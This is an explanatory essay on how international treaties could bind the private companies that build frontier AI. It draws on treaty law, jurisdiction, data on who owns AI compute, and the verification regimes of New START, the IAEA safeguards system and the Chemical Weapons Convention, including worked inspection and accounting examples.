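# State-based treaties and privately built frontier AI

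## Who builds frontier AI, and whom does a treaty bind?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called training compute and measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. Nearly all frontier developers, the organisations that train these models, are private companies. Some researchers and officials want international rules for them, and usually cite as precedents the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both are agreements between states, so companies cannot join them. The nuclear treaties depend at best partly on governments owning the technology, though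 many people suppose they work only for that reason.

### What a treaty is, and who can join one

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law (English text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht*, 1969). According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 118 states had ratified the convention by February 2026. The United States has not, though it accepts much of the text as customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them as law.

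States join treaties by consent. Signature often comes early and commits a state to little. A state usually becomes bound by ratifying the treaty, or by acceding to it if it did not sign. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (copy in the UN refugee agency's archive) defines these as acts by which a state "establishes on the international plane its consent to be bound". Only states that have taken this step, called states parties, have obligations under the treaty, so an AI treaty without the United States or China would not cover many of the most important developers.

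International organisations such as the UN can also make treaties. States negotiated a separate convention for these treaties, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), which was still marked "Not yet in force" in a 2005 printing. Neither convention covers agreements with companies.

In 1952 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide whether an agreement between a government and a company could count as a treaty. Iran had signed an oil agreement in 1933 with a British firm, the Anglo-Persian (later Anglo-Iranian) Oil Company, and the Iranian parliament had ratified it. In 1951 Iran nationalised the industry. Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, so the British government took up the company's claim under diplomatic protection, a state's right to pursue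 a wrong done to one of its nationals.

The International Court of Justice decided *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952) on a narrow question of jurisdiction. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, and the judges read its declaration as covering only treaties that Iran had accepted after ratifying the declaration in 1932. The 1933 agreement was late enough to qualify, and Britain argued that it was also a treaty stipulation because it had settled a dispute between the two governments through League of Nations mediation. The judges disagreed and found by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). vLex's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha*, a report of a later lawsuit that the company brought in Japan, records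 the finding that the agreement was a private-law contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

The same reasoning applies today to a safety agreement between a government and an AI developer. It may be a valid contract, and a court may enforce it, but it gives other states no treaty rights.

Treaties change what companies may do through the domestic law of states. In a monist legal system, such as that of the Netherlands, a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the state is bound by it, and judges can apply clauses that are precise enough. In a dualist system, such as the United Kingdom's, a treaty changes nothing for people and companies until the legislature passes a law that gives effect to it. The difference matters less for arms control treaties, whose clauses tend to take the form "each State Party shall prohibit". Such a clause contains no penalty that a judge could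 impose on a company, so even a monist state has to pass a law that sets one.

### Which state can regulate which company

To regulate a company, a state needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the company itself, its property or its conduct. Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, sets out the standard grounds.

A state's clearest basis for regulation is territory. It may regulate whatever happens inside its borders, so France can set rules for an American company's data centre in France. A state may also regulate its nationals abroad, including companies. A company normally has the nationality of the country under whose law it is registered. A French subsidiary of an American parent is therefore French, and the United States can regulate it most easily through the parent.

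The effects principle is the contested ground. It allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A US federal court set it out in 1945 in a case about the aluminium trade, and the European Union has relied on it in antitrust cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. States do not agree on its exact content. Kamminga also warns that a law that fits one of these grounds may still be unlawful, and that governments tend to pick whichever ground suits the policy they already have.

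International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey try a French national over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas, but it also stated that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The United States can therefore forbid an American company to train a certain model in Norway and fine the company at home if it disobeys, but it cannot send inspectors into the Norwegian building unless Norway agrees. An inspection treaty is largely a way to obtain that agreement in advance.

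States use these longer-reaching grounds for jurisdiction more than they once did. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), which the UN's International Law Commission prepared in 2006, lists the growing number of multinational corporations among the causes.

### Who owns the models, the chips and the data centres

Five American groups do much of the frontier work. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power each used in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The right-hand column draws mainly on Epoch AI's companion resource, *AI Chip Owners*.

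| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025: median (90% interval), in H100-equivalents | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | Rents nearly all, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | Mostly its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | Rents nearly all, mainly from Amazon and Google |
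| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | Mostly its parent's, plus some rented cloud capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | Mostly its own group's |

The intervals are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity year by year, so the order of the top few is uncertain.

The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, which is also one of the country's largest cloud providers; Moonshot AI; and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. These are also companies, but the line between private and public is less clear in China because state-backed funds have bought stakes in some of them, including Zhipu. Europe's best-known frontier firm is Mistral, in France. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but its parent company is American.

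The developers own their models. Most of the leading American developers keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek and Mistral, among others, have published the weights of many of their models, and nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

AI chips and frontier models have different owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The estimates count chips sold to Chinese companies in a separate category for China, which does not imply that the Chinese government owns them. Much of this hardware is used for other work, such as ranking advertisements or serving cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that a lot of the world's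 AI compute is not used by the top frontier developers. Rules on chips would therefore apply to many firms that do not train frontier models.

Data centres can involve several more companies. In a plan for the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI recorded from reports of early 2025, Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. If a treaty put a reporting duty on "the operator", the drafters would have to say which of these companies they meant.

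### From public laboratories to private campuses

Private companies' dominance of AI computing is recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, used AI chips, and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of their day. Companies owned less than 40% of the combined performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest has mixed ownership.

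According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of governments' machines grew by about 1.8 times a year, while that of companies' machines grew by 2.7 times. The public share therefore fell even though governments sold nothing off. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 AI chips and a hardware cost of about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips and a cost of about $7 billion. The US Department of Energy built Summit for science in general, so the early public share is weak evidence that governments once led in training AI models.

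The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and adding a single system can shift the totals. Pilz and colleagues nonetheless consider the move to private ownership robust. They think they may have understated it, because companies disclose less than public laboratories do. The estimate that five companies held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025 is based on chip sales instead, and it also suggests that most AI compute is privately owned.

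The performance in the dataset is equally concentrated by location, with the United States hosting about 75% of it in March 2025 and China about 15%.

### The parts that can sit in different countries

A frontier developer is seldom in one place. The parts that can come under different governments are these:

- **The parent company.** Its home state can regulate it by nationality, wherever it works.
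- **The subsidiary.** It is a separate legal person with a nationality of its own, and its host government can regulate it even if every important decision comes from abroad.
- **The staff.** Researchers live under the law of the country where they work, and often hold the passport of another. What they know travels with them.
- **The data centre.** The host state has jurisdiction by territory and the operator's home state by nationality. At the planned Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 builds, American companies help to operate, and OpenAI is the intended user.
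- **The cloud customer.** Whoever rents the chips may be in a third country. Chinese companies can rent computing power offshore, for instance, which complicates US export controls on chips.
- **The copy of the weights.** A company may store copies in several countries to serve its users there, and a thief can take one anywhere. A copy works without the developer's help.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value, which is probably an undercount. These shares are first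 estimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, representing 36% of the value.

When a country pays for a data centre on its own soil, Washington may thus also have a legal claim on the company that runs it. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim does not guarantee control. Whether a government gets its way depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and agreements with the other states involved.

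The small number of firms makes the task easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. He notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. His argument assumes that better models will keep needing far more compute, and he grants that it would be much weaker if developers found methods that need less compute or learned to spread training over many sites.

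Proposals for reaching these companies through a treaty rely on three mechanisms. With licensing, a government bans unlicensed frontier training and writes the treaty's requirements into the licence conditions. With national implementing laws, each state party passes legislation that turns its treaty promise into duties for the people and companies under its jurisdiction. With direct obligations, the treaty itself places duties on the company, and no national law is needed to create them.

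## Do nuclear treaties assume that governments own the dangerous technology?

Critics of using nuclear treaties as a model for AI often begin with who builds the technology. Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, raised this objection in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI work. He said that nuclear weapons, perhaps all of them, are "owned and operated by governments", while AI comes mostly from large private companies. He presented this as a difficulty for his own proposal but still defended it.

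Academic writers make similar objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart point to the role of non-state actors in AI research. Hausenloy and Dennis, as well as Zaidi and Dafoe, raise the same problem for an "IAEA for AI". Cha and Vermeer contrast private industry's dominance of AI with early state control of nuclear technology. Hatz accepts that the two fields differ but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

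Cha and Vermeer limit the claim with the word "early", and Scher limits it with the word "weapons". Governments own nuclear weapons, but they do not own all the uranium, reactors and fuel plants that the IAEA inspects, and they did not own them all when states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What New START counted

Arms control treaties do assume that governments own the dangerous technology, as critics say. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was in force from 5 February 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026. Each government could deploy at most 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, carrying at most 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each could have at most 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

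The treaty's counting rules applied to equipment that belonged to the two countries' armed forces. Each re-entry vehicle (the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere) mounted on a deployed missile counted as one warhead. Each deployed heavy bomber also counted as one, however many warheads it could carry.

Private firms built some of the missiles these treaties limited. Lockheed Martin makes the US Navy's Trident II, for example. New START dealt with this by covering a new missile only once it first left the production facility. Under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors lived near Salt Lake City and watched the gate of a Hercules company plant that had made Pershing missile motors, while American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. So two governments could agree to put foreign inspectors at a private factory, though this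 one had made the motors for the US Army.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the host's crew exposed its front section but kept the re-entry vehicles covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. The pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020. They never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

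In a treaty like New START, the government that promises a limit also owns the weapons being limited. A US president could meet a New START limit by giving an order to the Navy, but would need some legal power over AI companies to meet a limit on private training runs.

### Whose plants the safeguards cover

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each state party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). The safeguards apply to uranium, thorium and plutonium "in all peaceful nuclear activities within the territory of such State", under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere (BNRA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Article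 III, paragraph 1).

Whether the article applies therefore depends on territory, jurisdiction and control, regardless of who owns the material. It distinguishes peaceful from military activity, so it covers both a government's civilian research reactor and a private company's fuel plant.

The details are in the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its first two paragraphs repeat the wording of Article III. Older agreements covered only specified facilities or materials, as an IAEA comparison of the two types explains, so a state could have one plant under inspection and another outside it. Under INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities.

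Several clauses in nuclear safeguards agreements would make little sense if governments ran every plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must protect "commercial and industrial secrets". A state can ask it to draw a separate accounting boundary around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, and must ask the operator to do what they need. The agency may also reimburse the state "or persons under its jurisdiction" for unusual expenses caused by a special request.

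One clause is direct evidence against the common claim that nuclear treaties assume governments own the technology. In deciding how intensively to inspect a plant, the IAEA has to consider how well the state's own accounting system works, including how far plant operators are "functionally independent" of it. An accountant from the same organisation as the plant is a weaker check than an outside one. Functional independence does not require private ownership, since a state company can answer to a separate regulator. But under this clause, a government that both runs the plants and keeps the books is clearly not the ideal case.

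Commercial interests also shaped the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967 that inspections would disrupt their commercial plants and expose trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states escaped inspection. The dispute became a serious obstacle to the treaty. On 2 December President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer two days later.

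Fully inspecting the facilities covered by the offers would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Australia proposed a compromise under which the IAEA would fully inspect only plants that had advanced designs or were important to international competition. The resulting US agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, with a list of more than 200 eligible facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA chose two commercial reactors and a commercial fuel plant. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, some for full safeguards and others for reporting only. The agreement also requires the IAEA to take account of the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar American firms, a clause that is needed only because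 firms are involved.

American safeguards are voluntary, and Washington may remove a facility from the list of those eligible for inspection if the facility takes on national security work. The safeguards do not test whether the United States is making weapons, which the treaty allows it to do. Better evidence comes from states that must accept safeguards, where private companies also run safeguarded plants. Kansai Electric Power operates reactors in Japan, and Cameco, a publicly traded company, processes uranium and makes reactor fuel in Canada.

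### How the United States replaced ownership with licences

The critics' description fits the United States in 1946. That year's Atomic Energy Act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private contractors still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide ran uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

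Congress ended the government's monopoly in two steps. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under a licence from the commission, but the government still owned the enriched uranium and leased it to them. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let companies own the fuel as well, and required private ownership of power-reactor fuel after June 1973. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, American companies had been allowed to own enriched uranium for nearly four years.

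The government kept control of the material after it stopped owning it. Federal law still requires a licence to possess enriched uranium, with conditions on security, measurement and record-keeping. The government could then use the same licence to meet a treaty obligation, because every company the treaty might concern already answered to one regulator.

### From a fuel plant's ledger to the IAEA

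Suppose a private American company makes fuel for power reactors. It processes 500 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4.5% uranium-235, the fissile isotope. The IAEA has picked the plant from the eligible list for full safeguards.

The company's treaty-related duties come from Part 75 of the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. According to the federal government's online text, eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), Part 75 applies to everyone with an NRC licence, except for facilities that the government links to national security. It defines a "person" to include corporations and most government agencies. Its legal basis includes sections of the Atomic Energy Act on civil and criminal penalties.

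The NRC first tells the company in writing that its plant is subject to IAEA safeguards. The company must then supply the facility information that eCFR's *Facilities* requires and an opening inventory of its nuclear material. For accounting, the plant is divided into material balance areas, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves.

The company then ships four fuel assemblies to a power station. Together they contain 1,840 kg of uranium, including 82.8 kg of uranium-235. Staff record the shipment on Form 741, the standard form for transfers, and the data go into a national nuclear material database. The US government uses such records to prepare an inventory change report for the IAEA. Under the model agreement, a state must send this report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change took place. The report lists the shipment in grams, as 1,840,000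 g of uranium and 82,800 g of uranium-235.

The shipment is slightly larger than what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The model agreement uses the term without giving numbers. The IAEA's working figures are these:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
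| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium, or thorium | 20 tonnes |

At 4.5% enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 means about 1.7 tonnes of uranium. Nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

At least once a year the company stops production, cleans out its equipment and measures its uranium. The accountants add receipts to the opening inventory, subtract shipments and other removals, and compare the result with the measured stock. If the recorded stock is 95,000 kg and the measured stock is 94,700 kg, the material unaccounted for is 300 kg of uranium. That contains 13.5 kg of uranium-235, or 18% of a significant quantity.

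A gap of that size need not mean theft, because no plant can weigh and sample perfectly. For uranium fuel fabrication, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.3%. On 500 tonnes that is 1,500 kg of uranium, containing 67.5 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors can detect a loss 95% of the time, with false alarms only 5% of the time, if the loss is at least about 3.3 times the uncertainty. In this case the threshold is about 222 kg of uranium-235, or about three significant quantities. Inspectors relying on the accounts alone would therefore often miss the diversion of one significant quantity, so the agency also uses seals, cameras and visits.

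The model agreement limits those visits by a formula based on "effective kilograms". For uranium at this enrichment, that is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so this plant has 500,000 × 0.045², or about 1,012. A plant with five or fewer gets at most one routine inspection a year. The limit for this plant is at least 100 inspector-days a year and rises with the amount of material. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice for such a plant, though it can make some visits unannounced.

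Even when IAEA inspectors arrive at its plant, the company also deals with its own government. Under Part 75, it may not admit an inspector until the NRC has confirmed the person's credentials, and it must telephone the NRC within an hour if it needs to check them. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout, and the company must let them examine its records and watch its measurements. The IAEA has rights against the United States, and Part 75 turns those rights into duties for the company.

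The NRC first proposed Part 75 in May 1978 and published the final rule on 31 July 1980, the day the president ratified the agreement with the IAEA. According to an NRC staff paper, the final version came with matching changes to the rules for licensing uranium, reactors and other nuclear material. Two proposed rules in the NRC's current overhaul, one on microreactors and one on reactor licensing and oversight, would affect Part 75 (Health Physics Society [HPS], 2026). Changes to NRC rules do not alter the United States' obligations to the IAEA.

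### Why the planners of 1946 wanted international ownership

Some of the first proposals for nuclear control centered on ownership, but they aimed to keep the technology out of governments' hands. The US State Department published one such proposal, a report by a board of consultants, in March 1946. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, led the board, which wrote the report for a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the report's ideas.

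The consultants believed that a ban on atomic weapons would not provide security if it depended only on "inspection and similar police-like methods". The same mines, reactors and enrichment plants could serve power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with them. Countries that could lawfully run such plants would fear one another and start to compete. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would spend their careers as inspectors, checking other people's work instead of doing their own.

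The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control uranium and thorium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries and their citizens could do less dangerous work under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because if no country could lawfully have its own enrichment plant, finding one would prove a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

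Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it never accepted the plan. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union refused because it believed the plan would lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

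The consultants thus considered it dangerous for a national government to own enrichment plants, even if it owned every one in its territory, since governments were the most likely to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later left the plants with their owners and relied on inspection, which the consultants had distrusted.

Governments' distrust of one another was sometimes justified. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how Iran secretly began an illegal nuclear programme, which the IAEA inspected after whistleblowers revealed it. The agency found a violation but could not punish Iran. It reported Iran to the Security Council, and any further response depended on sanctions and negotiations between governments. The violator was a state, and it controlled everything the inspectors needed to see.

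### What safeguards need instead of ownership

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has suggested that the agency's experience with industry could be useful for AI. He made the suggestion in a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi came out against global control of artificial intelligence"). He was sceptical of what people call AI governance, because he thought it almost impossible to cover everything that happens in Russia, China and the United States. But he called it very important to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, to have "certain minimum guarantees".

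Rosatom is an awkward example here because it is a Russian state corporation, owned by the same government that has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to a private fuel company in Japan or the United States, which the agency reaches through a regulator. Grossi named no legal basis for his guarantees, so his remark is better evidence of interest than of a workable method.

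The regulator can do its part only if the state knows every operator and can compel each one. The NRC can pass on the IAEA's requirements because nobody may lawfully hold enriched uranium without notifying the agency. A company must also notify the NRC before starting any activity that may fall under the safeguards agreement. In the European Union, Euratom, a supranational body, does much of the accounting for nuclear material, but it too knows who the operators are. The system is weaker where a government does not know what private traders are doing, as when the A. Q. Khan network sold enrichment technology through firms in several countries.

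Under the model agreement, a state that exports nuclear material remains responsible for it until the importing state takes over, at a point the two agree on and no later than the material's arrival. A state does not become responsible merely because a shipment passes through its territory, so each batch has one responsible government at a time. Model weights stored in data centres in five countries could not be recorded under a single government in this way.

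Safeguards also need a material that people can count. If 1,840 kg of uranium leave a plant for a power station, the plant has 1,840 kg less and the power station should have 1,840 kg more, and an inspector can compare the two records. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer's inventory would still balance after the theft.

Many proposals concentrate on chips because buyers cannot copy them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, still rejects the nuclear comparison, arguing that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium even though few companies make up the chip supply chain. Smugglers have already moved many advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need. Some of the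 works Hatz reviewed are more hopeful. Baker thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as verifying past nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the technical methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that publishing a model's weights has no close nuclear parallel.

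The smuggling is a weaker objection than it looks, because it shows only that the present controls leak. A system that recorded every chip from the factory onwards would work differently. The point about algorithms is harder to answer. The IAEA can use the same 75 kg figure year after year because the physics of a bomb does not change, but regulators would have to lower a limit on training compute each time developers learned to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

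## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention reach private factories?

Nuclear safeguards cover an industry whose companies already need a licence for almost everything they do. The chemical industry is much bigger, and most of its plants make dyes, plastics or pesticides without any comparable permit. The Chemical Weapons Convention nevertheless opens thousands of them to international inspectors. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 states parties. By the end of August 2025, its treaty body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

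Article VI of the convention requires each state party to make sure everyone under its jurisdiction uses toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Article VII requires it to pass criminal laws and set up a national authority, the office that collects declarations from companies and deals with the treaty body. These duties reach companies through national rules, such as the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, which cover "commercial entities and individuals".

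### Three lists of chemicals

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, so a ban on all of them would have shut down much of the chemical industry. The negotiators instead sorted the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their value for weapons and their importance to the civilian economy. Schedule 1 covers weapons and a few of their direct ingredients, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

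The convention also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because they could switch to making more dangerous ones. The thresholds below are per site per year.

| Category | Example | Company must declare above | OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulphur mustard | 100 g | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A (toxic chemicals) | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of the others | 10 kg of BZ, 1 tonne of the others |
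| Schedule 2, part B (ingredients) | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration threshold is a tenth of the inspection threshold, according to the British national authority's guidance to companies (UKNA, 2025). *Thresholds*, from India's national authority (NACWC), gives the same ratio as a general guide. The gap lets the OPCW see sites that are approaching the size at which it could inspect them.

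### A year at a thiodiglycol plant

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes. One chemical step turns it into sulphur mustard, the blister agent that Iraq used against Iran in the 1980s. At the time, Western companies sold the solvent and asked buyers few questions, and the Baltimore firm Alcolac pleaded guilty to illegally exporting some that went to Iran.

Suppose a British company plans to make 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026 and sell 35 tonnes to a nearby ink maker. The planned output is six times the inspection threshold and could, in principle, yield about 78 tonnes of mustard gas.

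The company has to report before it produces anything. The treaty's rules, given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, require the government to declare expected production at least 60 days before the year begins, which for 2026 means early November 2025. If the company decides during the year to make something undeclared, the government must report the change at least five days before the work starts. The declaration of actual production is due within 90 days of the end of the year, which for 2026 means by 31 March 2027.

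The company declares the address of the site, the building where the plant stands, the plant's capacity, the tonnage, and whether the equipment can make other products. It also declares whether its customers are manufacturers or traders and which countries it exports to. It does not have to disclose the recipe, the price or the customers' names under the treaty. The ink maker has to declare too, because the Schedule 2 rules cover anyone who processes or consumes more than the threshold.

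Both companies send their data to the British national authority, which deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Britain has no minimum threshold for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so 253 organisations reported small quantities in 2025. The national authority combines the figures and sends them over a secure link to the OPCW in The Hague. Companies do not report to the OPCW themselves. *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes the national authority as the only official institution entitled to share information with its staff.

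The OPCW then decides which sites to inspect. A new Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets a first inspection within a year of its first declaration. The inspectors assess how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores and how easily it could switch to making weapons, and the OPCW uses their assessment to decide how often to return. It may inspect the site at most twice a year, at times the company cannot predict. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants mostly by weighted random draw.

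The British authorities get at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site. When the team arrives, the company describes the plant and its safety rules. In India the NACWC sends escort officers ahead to help the company prepare this briefing. The inspection can last up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors check that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that production matches the declaration and that none of the thiodiglycol has gone to a forbidden use.

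Much of the checking is arithmetic. Manufacturers make thiodiglycol from ethylene oxide and hydrogen sulphide, and 60 tonnes of it requires at least 43 tonnes of ethylene oxide and 17 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide. If the purchase records show 60 tonnes of ethylene oxide, the company has to explain where the rest went. Inspectors can follow the pipes from the delivery point to the reactor, read the control equipment and look at the waste. The treaty's list of areas to inspect includes the outside of the reaction vessels but not the inside. Inspectors can also use samples to check whether the plant contains a listed chemical that the company did not declare.

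### How a company keeps its secrets

The convention protects trade secrets in several ways. A company reports a Schedule 3 plant's output in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a rival who saw the form would learn little. After the first visit to a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW and the government normally sign a facility agreement that sets out what inspectors will see on later visits.

If inspectors want to see other parts of the site that no agreement covers, the rules of managed access apply. They allow inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a company may remove sensitive papers from an office, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose a number of rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If the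 government withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is going on there.

A separate Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles the information. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW. Governments can classify what they submit, and one state that used to own chemical weapons appears in the OPCW's public reports only as "a State Party".

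Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which any state party can request at short notice for any site in another's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. No state has ever requested one, so negotiators who cite managed access as a precedent can draw only on routine visits and exercises. Nobody has tried managed access against a government or company that was determined to cheat.

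### If an American company refuses entry

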